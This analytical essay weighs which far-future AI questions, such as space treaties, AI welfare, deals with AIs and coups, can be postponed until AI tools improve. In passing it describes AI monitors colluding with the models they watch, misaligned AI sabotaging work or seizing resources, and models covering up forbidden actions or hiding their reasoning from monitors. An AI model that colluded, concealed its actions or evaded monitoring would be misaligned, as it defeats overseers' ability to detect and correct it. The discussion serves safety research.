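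If decision-makers rely on AI too readily, they can lose the ability to tell when it is wrong. Carlsmith worries somewhat that handing safety work to AI will weaken people's understanding and control, even if the systems behave broadly as intended. He thinks the benefits probably outweigh this risk. For a decision that can't be undone, such as a permanent division of space, the risk is still a good reason to have some people who understand the question well enough to object.

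### When human research would become redundant

Human research on a question becomes redundant when another year of it would no longer improve the decision it informs. For that to happen, AI has to do every part of the research at least as well as the best people, including the parts that people can check only by thinking. People must also have good evidence that the AI is reliable on those parts and that its successors will be too. Somebody must have set aside computing power and time for the question, and the people in charge must be ready to act on the answer.

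Matching the top experts isn't enough. Carlsmith separates his milestone from what he calls "hand-off", when people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the AI's research sound and safe. Between the two, AI could do nearly all the work while the last human researchers mostly reviewed results as they came out, stepping in only when they found a problem.

Danger could remain even after a successful hand-off, but people couldn't reduce it further by doing the research themselves. The hand-off would affect newcomers first, because someone starting a three-year course needs her skills to be useful for some time after it ends, while a trained researcher can usefully carry on until AI overtakes her.

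Researchers can test whether AI can do their work, and Cotra wants the organisations that Open Philanthropy funds to do so repeatedly. A group that studies space governance could give each new model a question that the group has answered in unpublished work, then ask outside experts to compare the two answers without knowing which is which. If the experts kept preferring the model's answers, the group would have a strong reason to stop writing its own and start checking the model's. The test depends on the experts' judgement, though, and on a question like this they might prefer the more persuasive answer to the correct one.

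## Which far-future questions can wait, and which cannot?

Even a perfectly reliable AI can't advise people on a decision they have already made. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use this point in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* against the view that alignment is the only problem of advanced AI worth preparing for. On that view, a misaligned superintelligence would take over and make every other problem irrelevant, while an aligned one would solve the other problems for us.

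MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can wait. If AI soon makes drug discovery much faster, searching for drugs by hand today will make a difference only until then. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, or for technology that changes what people want, because they expect both to come late. They think other problems can't wait, either because they will arrive before an aligned superintelligence or because the best solutions will no longer be available by then.

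### Decisions that come before the tools

AI may become good at misleading the public before it can help govern AI that does so. A power grab would be harder to recover from than public deception. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a small group could use AI well short of superintelligence to take complete control of a country or an AI company. That group would also control the superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could ask it to restore the balance of power.

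Other problems come late, but people must start work on the solutions early. Countries are now settling norms for autonomous weapons, and those norms may affect how many armed drones they build later. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence wouldn't necessarily shorten that by much. Political terms also last years, so the officials in power when superintelligence arrives may have won election before anyone knew it was coming.

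To show how little time officials might have, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century's technological progress happening in ten years. At that speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. The United States and China could promise each other that whichever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a country to prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having all of it.

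This assumes that a country values its first share of resources more than its last. Suppose the value of a share is its square root, and one country has an 80 per cent chance of winning the race while the other has 20 per cent. They can agree to split everything 80 to 20 or let the winner take it all.

| Whose position | Value with the agreement | Value without it |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite, before the race is decided | 0.89 | 0.80 |
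| Outsider, before the race is decided | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Favourite, after winning | 0.89 | 1 |
| Outsider, after winning | 0.45 | 1 |

Both countries gain by agreeing beforehand, but the winner would be better off without the agreement. They therefore have to make it early and make it hard to break, which MacAskill and Moorhouse admit is very challenging. The argument also fails for a leader who wants total dominance above all else. Still, it is a good reason to work on such agreements now, because although a superintelligence could probably draft a better one, the winner would by then have no reason to sign it.

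### A test with four parts

These reasons suggest four things to ask about any far-future question:

1. When will somebody make the first decision that depends on the answer?
2. Could people reverse that decision?
3. Will the people who need good tools have them by then?
4. How long will the answer need to gain acceptance?

It is easy to think only of the grandest decision, such as how to divide the galaxies, and overlook an earlier and duller one that settles much of it. Reversibility matters because a mistake that a government can repeal in a year costs only about a year. The important date is when the decision becomes hard to undo:

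```
latest start  =  date the decision becomes hard to undo
                 −  time to gain acceptance
                 −  time to do the research with good tools
```

A question can wait if the tools will be available by the latest date that work on it can start. Otherwise, people have to start without them. Nobody knows these dates exactly, so in practice the test gives a probability that the tools will come in time, which can be used in Ord's calculation.

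Some answers also take time to carry out. A reader of *Which questions can't we punt?* observed that strategy is among the most purely intellectual kinds of work, while other preparations, such as monitoring for biological threats, involve delays that more thinking can't remove. If the right answer is to build a network of laboratories, the question has to be answered early enough to leave time to build them.

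In the same post, Vaintrob and colleagues briefly consider seven fields and suggest what to postpone in each. They give few reasons and say they are less confident about the specifics, so their suggestions are best taken as starting points.

### Space governance

Vaintrob and colleagues expect people to decide how to split up galaxies, and how to enforce the split, only after the early period, when they will have much better AI advice. They would still allow some scoping work now, and they think developing concepts or building coalitions around some ideas might be valuable.

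MacAskill and Moorhouse make the best case for starting now, and it begins with the Solar System. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so industry elsewhere in the Solar System could become far larger than industry on Earth. A country or company with a brief technological lead could make it permanent by claiming resources first. They compare this with Russia, which increased its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and is still powerful largely because of that land.

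In 2025 they thought countries were likely to make major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant agreement had stood effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. Rules that diplomats write with asteroid mining in mind could therefore become the precedent for everything farther out in space, even if the agreements come a few years later than expected.

| Question | First decision | Can people undo it? | Good tools by then? | Time to gain acceptance |
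|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns what a company mines on an asteroid? | Perhaps within a few years | With difficulty, once it is in a treaty | Doubtful | Years |
| Who may send probes to other stars? | Before the first launch | No, once fast probes have left | Probably | Years |
| How should people divide distant galaxies? | Before anyone claims them | Probably not | Very probably, if nobody launches early | Long, but it can start later |

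The question about galaxies can wait only if nobody sets off for them in the meantime. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99 per cent of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun puts out in a minute. Whoever reached a star system first might be able to defend it indefinitely. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send missions beyond the Solar System without broad consent. Hardly anyone in space law is thinking about such missions, so adding this rule to a new treaty might meet little opposition.

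A country with superintelligence could ignore the treaty. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that if a grab for resources clearly broke international law, other countries would be more likely to step in while they still could. Governments might not act that way, but a treaty clause takes little effort, and it would give later researchers the time that the case for waiting assumes they will have. A few specialists should work on mining rights and launch rules now, while questions about other galaxies can wait.

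### AI welfare

Vaintrob and colleagues would postpone questions such as which software around a model would improve its welfare. They think it is more useful to ask which systems deserve moral concern and when those might appear, what the public will come to believe, and which provisional measures make sense. They assume that large numbers of digital minds with their own welfare won't exist very soon. Anyone who doubts this has a reason to start work on the detailed questions now too.

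A reader replied that the best reason to work on AI welfare now is to avoid locking in bad norms or, more ambitiously, to set good ones while that is still easy. The reader also expected the subject to get wide attention soon, perhaps for misleading reasons, and thought that people who had studied it early could make the debate saner.

At least one company has already begun to set such norms. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. The ban applies only in extreme cases, where users are repeatedly cruel with no discernible purpose, according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*. People may still get frustrated with Claude, write dark fiction with it or test it for research. Anthropic enforces the ban mainly by letting Claude end the conversation, and the policy doesn't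 explicitly mention welfare, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic bans ‘cruel’ behaviour against its Claude AI*.

Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* traces the rule, which took effect on 12 November, back to August 2025, when Anthropic gave two of its models the ability to end abusive conversations. Anthropic said it was highly uncertain about its models' moral status and was looking for low-cost measures in case the models could have welfare.

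Anthropic made this decision long before anyone had a tool that could determine whether Claude has welfare. The rule is easy to reverse, since a company can rewrite its usage policy at any time. The habits that form around the rule and the way developers train models to talk about themselves may be harder to change. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote in September that Anthropic is in effect teaching Claude that it may be conscious. He thinks an AI that believes it has rights may be impossible to control.

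The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, has published a paper calling for the "neutralization" of AI systems so that nobody could claim they deserve rights. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, calls this a terrible idea that would damage both the systems' abilities and their alignment. He says that people who don't want AI worthy of rights should consider not building it.

The question of what developers should train models to say about their own welfare can't wait, because developers are already training models. One company's rule shows that people are setting norms without good answers, though it doesn't show that early norms last.

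With political rights, by contrast, the design of a fair voting system for digital minds can wait, provided that nobody gives them the vote first. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if every running copy of an AI had a vote, most of the power would go to whichever AI copied itself fastest. Those votes would be hard to take back.

### Deals with AI systems, and laws for them

People might offer an AI resources for its own aims in return for doing honest work or admitting that it is misaligned. Vaintrob and colleagues don't expect such deals to matter for safety in the early period. They would postpone working out exactly which aims would lead a misaligned AI to accept a deal rather than sabotage its work. They would still check whether AI systems capable of making deals will exist before people want to make them, and whether people will later regret not having built support for the idea.

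The best reason to start early on offers to reward AIs for cooperating is that an AI has to believe the offer. Suppose an AI has a 10 per cent chance of seizing everything it wants, and people offer it a fifth of what it wants if it cooperates. If it cares only about how much it gets on average, it should accept only if it thinks they are more than 50 per cent likely to keep their promise. Research in the last month before the offer couldn't establish that much trust. A company could start now by making small promises to its models and keeping them, and later models would probably learn about this from their training data.

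Contracts that a court would enforce might also help. MacAskill and Moorhouse see a case for letting digital minds own property, make contracts and sue people, partly because this would give them attractive alternatives to violence and deception. They warn that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving AI more legitimate power. The terms of a deal can wait until there is an AI to negotiate with, but people should start studying now how to make a believable promise.

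Vaintrob and colleagues also want to postpone designing a legal system for living alongside superintelligent agents. They think it is hard to know whether the same kinds of law will matter by then, or whether people will be trying to coexist with such agents at all. They prefer work on rules for weaker AI, particularly rules that lead naturally to whatever is needed later. They also favor studying what legal systems do for us now and whether other institutions could do it.

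But laws written for weaker AI may still be in force when stronger AI arrives. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for legislation that would require risk assessments and independent tests. It would also put outside evaluators inside AI companies, limit AI self-improvement and control the pace of development. If a legislature passes such a law in the next few years, it may not replace the law before superintelligence arrives.

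Legal researchers should therefore ask now how to write AI laws that are quick to revise. A law could expire on a set date, or some provisions could take effect only after a particular event. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest one such event, AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers, as a trigger for recognising an intelligence explosion. Researchers can postpone the question of how one superintelligent agent should sue another.

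### Acausal trade

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who can't communicate or affect one another. Each does something the other wants because it expects the other to do the same.

For example, suppose two copies of a program are in separate rooms, and each can either take one dollar for itself or give three dollars to the other. Whatever the other copy does, each is a dollar better off if it takes. But the copies run the same program, so they will make the same choice. They get three dollars each if they both give, and one dollar each if they both take. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a reason to give. Some people think a future civilisation could cooperate in a similar way with others too distant to contact, by working out what those others would want and do.

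Vaintrob and colleagues would clarify the basic concepts and look for cases where acausal trade might matter early. They tentatively doubt that more detailed arguments would have much effect on what people do in the early period.

Using AI to monitor AI may raise one of these questions early. If the monitor is a copy of the model it watches, a model disposed to cheat might predict that the monitor will not report it, and the two could collude without communicating. Researchers can test for this, and a company that relies on such monitoring needs the result before it gives its models more freedom.

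There is also a small chance that an AI will commit itself to a bad bargain before anybody has thought the subject through. But its developers could try to train it not to make such commitments until people have studied them, just as a treaty could delay missions to other stars. That training doesn't require a theory of what to offer a civilisation on the far side of the universe, so the theory can wait, and the case for postponing it is about as strong as for any question in AI strategy.

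### Coups that need strong AI

Coup leaders have always needed other people to carry out their orders. With strong enough AI, a small group might not need them. Vaintrob and colleagues think it may be important to guard against nearer-term coups and to build coalitions that will guard against later ones. They see relatively little case for working directly on later coups today, although they would study how early precedents might affect them.

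The case for working on them now is again that people may agree to more before they know who will have power. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that virtually everyone in the United States might currently agree that no single person or tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who stands to gain power from AI, those people will do more to keep it, and they may oppose safeguards that nearly everyone would support today.

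AI companies also have to decide which orders their models should refuse. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a model instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the president. What should it do if the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional, and how sure must it be before it refuses? Companies already write documents that describe how their models should behave, and the norms in them could carry over to superintelligent advisers. A company's staff can change the text in an afternoon, but they may not be able to after somebody has used a more obedient model to take over the company.

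The question of which orders an AI should refuse can't wait. The details of how to protect a fully automated army from its own commander can, because nobody yet knows how such an army would work. But somebody should work them out before a government builds one.

### Alignment of superintelligence

Vaintrob and colleagues would postpone part of this field too. They object mainly to planning for a superintelligence arriving in a world much like today's, and to studying agents as their intelligence approaches some limit. They would keep working on the dangers of weaker systems, on better concepts and on the pressures that determine which kinds of AI people build and deploy. They would also try to build AI that is safe enough to trust with harder problems. They grant that working directly on superintelligence could be reasonable on some views of the future.

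The argument against postponing any of these questions is that nobody has a solution and there may be little time left to find one. Davis, in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. Hubinger adds that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to find one.

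Companies are also making decisions that depend on how well they can align the next model. Mathur reports that Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January to strengthen its safeguards and improve alignment, and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. The delay is at least six weeks, which Amodei considers substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Research that takes years must start long before such a decision if it is to inform it.

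How to tell whether an AI is doing honest and competent alignment research has to be worked out first, because a failure could be permanent and people can't rely on AI to settle whether AI is reliable. How an aligned superintelligence should balance the interests of people alive today against those of people a million years from now can wait, as long as its makers can still correct it. If its first goals were final, that question would be urgent too.

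### A cheap first look

Every verdict above depends on guesses about dates, some of which will be wrong. Vaintrob and colleagues therefore advise doing a little work even on questions that should wait. If returns are logarithmic, the first work on a question is also the most productive.

Suppose a group of researchers believes that 20 questions can wait, with a 5 per cent chance of being wrong about each. One person could study every question for two weeks in a total of 40 weeks. If two weeks is enough to spot an early deadline, the group should expect to find one question that can't wait. That is well worth 40 weeks of one person's time, but studying every question for a year would take 20 years.

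A first look at a far-future question should start with timing. Someone studying space governance could find out which treaties diplomats are negotiating, and when they expect to sign them, before she reads anything about fair division. She could then write down a rough answer to use if better tools don't arrive, and note what would make the question urgent enough to return to, such as a government announcing a plan to mine asteroids.

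Vaintrob and colleagues also suggest imagining that an intelligence explosion began a year ago and that things have gone badly wrong, then asking what you wish you had understood earlier. The exercise draws people's attention to decisions and away from whichever subject interests them most. It is less useful for very distant events. Vaintrob and colleagues are sceptical of attempts to reason back from the far future through several eras to what people should do today, because each step has so many possibilities.

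It makes sense to have at least one real expert on some subjects even if most of the work on them can wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse say this of nanotechnology, because it could affect other problems in ways only a specialist would notice.

### What researchers are choosing

Some safety researchers have already moved to questions whose answers could be useful sooner. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking models into components and describing how these work together. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has turned to research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new ways of describing how models think.

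He gives several reasons for the change. Models have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why. Such behaviour may also become harder to catch by reading a model's written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team therefore wants better ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

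Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems that stand directly in the way of AGI going well and that suit its particular strengths.

These changes fit the just-in-time approach, but they are weak evidence for the obsolescence argument. Needing to investigate misbehaving models would be a good reason to change direction even if AI never made research easier. An 18-month limit would also be a bad rule for a whole field, because nobody would start work on a treaty that takes five years to negotiate or a theory that takes ten years to develop.

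Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2025), a research scientist at Anthropic, bases his advice on the progress of AI. In his August talk, *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, he told researchers to make sure that a project will still matter when they finish it. He warned them against working extremely hard for two years on something they could do in three days if they waited two years to start. He recommended focused projects in fairly large groups, which can finish quickly. This approach discourages open-ended exploration, a consequence he called horrifying but probably unavoidable.

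Sohl-Dickstein also draws on "The Bitter Lesson", an essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton observes that general methods that use more computing power eventually perform best. Researchers once spent whole careers hand-designing the features that let computers recognise images, and larger models trained on more data made that work irrelevant. He therefore advises people to avoid problems that scale alone will solve and to choose work that becomes more useful as AI improves. On this advice, a set of test problems for AI research on digital minds would be a better project than a long essay on the subject.

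Some of his advice favours starting early. He argues that small choices near the beginning of a period of exponential growth can have enormous consequences. Around 1980, two scientists proposed a standard way of exchanging emails, and people can still email anyone, whichever service they use. Nobody did the same for chat until a decade later, so people can mostly chat only with others on the same service. Such examples are easy to find because people remember the early choices that lasted, so they are little help in estimating how often early choices last. But they do support the case for establishing good norms for AI welfare or asteroid mining before bad ones take hold.

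A conversation with a graduate student prompted Sohl-Dickstein's talk. The student expected AGI in about three years but planned to spend two more years on a PhD, do postdoctoral research, and then see which faculty jobs were available. Sohl-Dickstein urged his audience to plan their careers around the dates they say they believe. A researcher has the same problem if she expects excellent AI tools by 2029 but is starting a five-year study of how to divide the galaxies, or if she expects a space treaty in 2027 but plans to leave mining rights until the 2030s.
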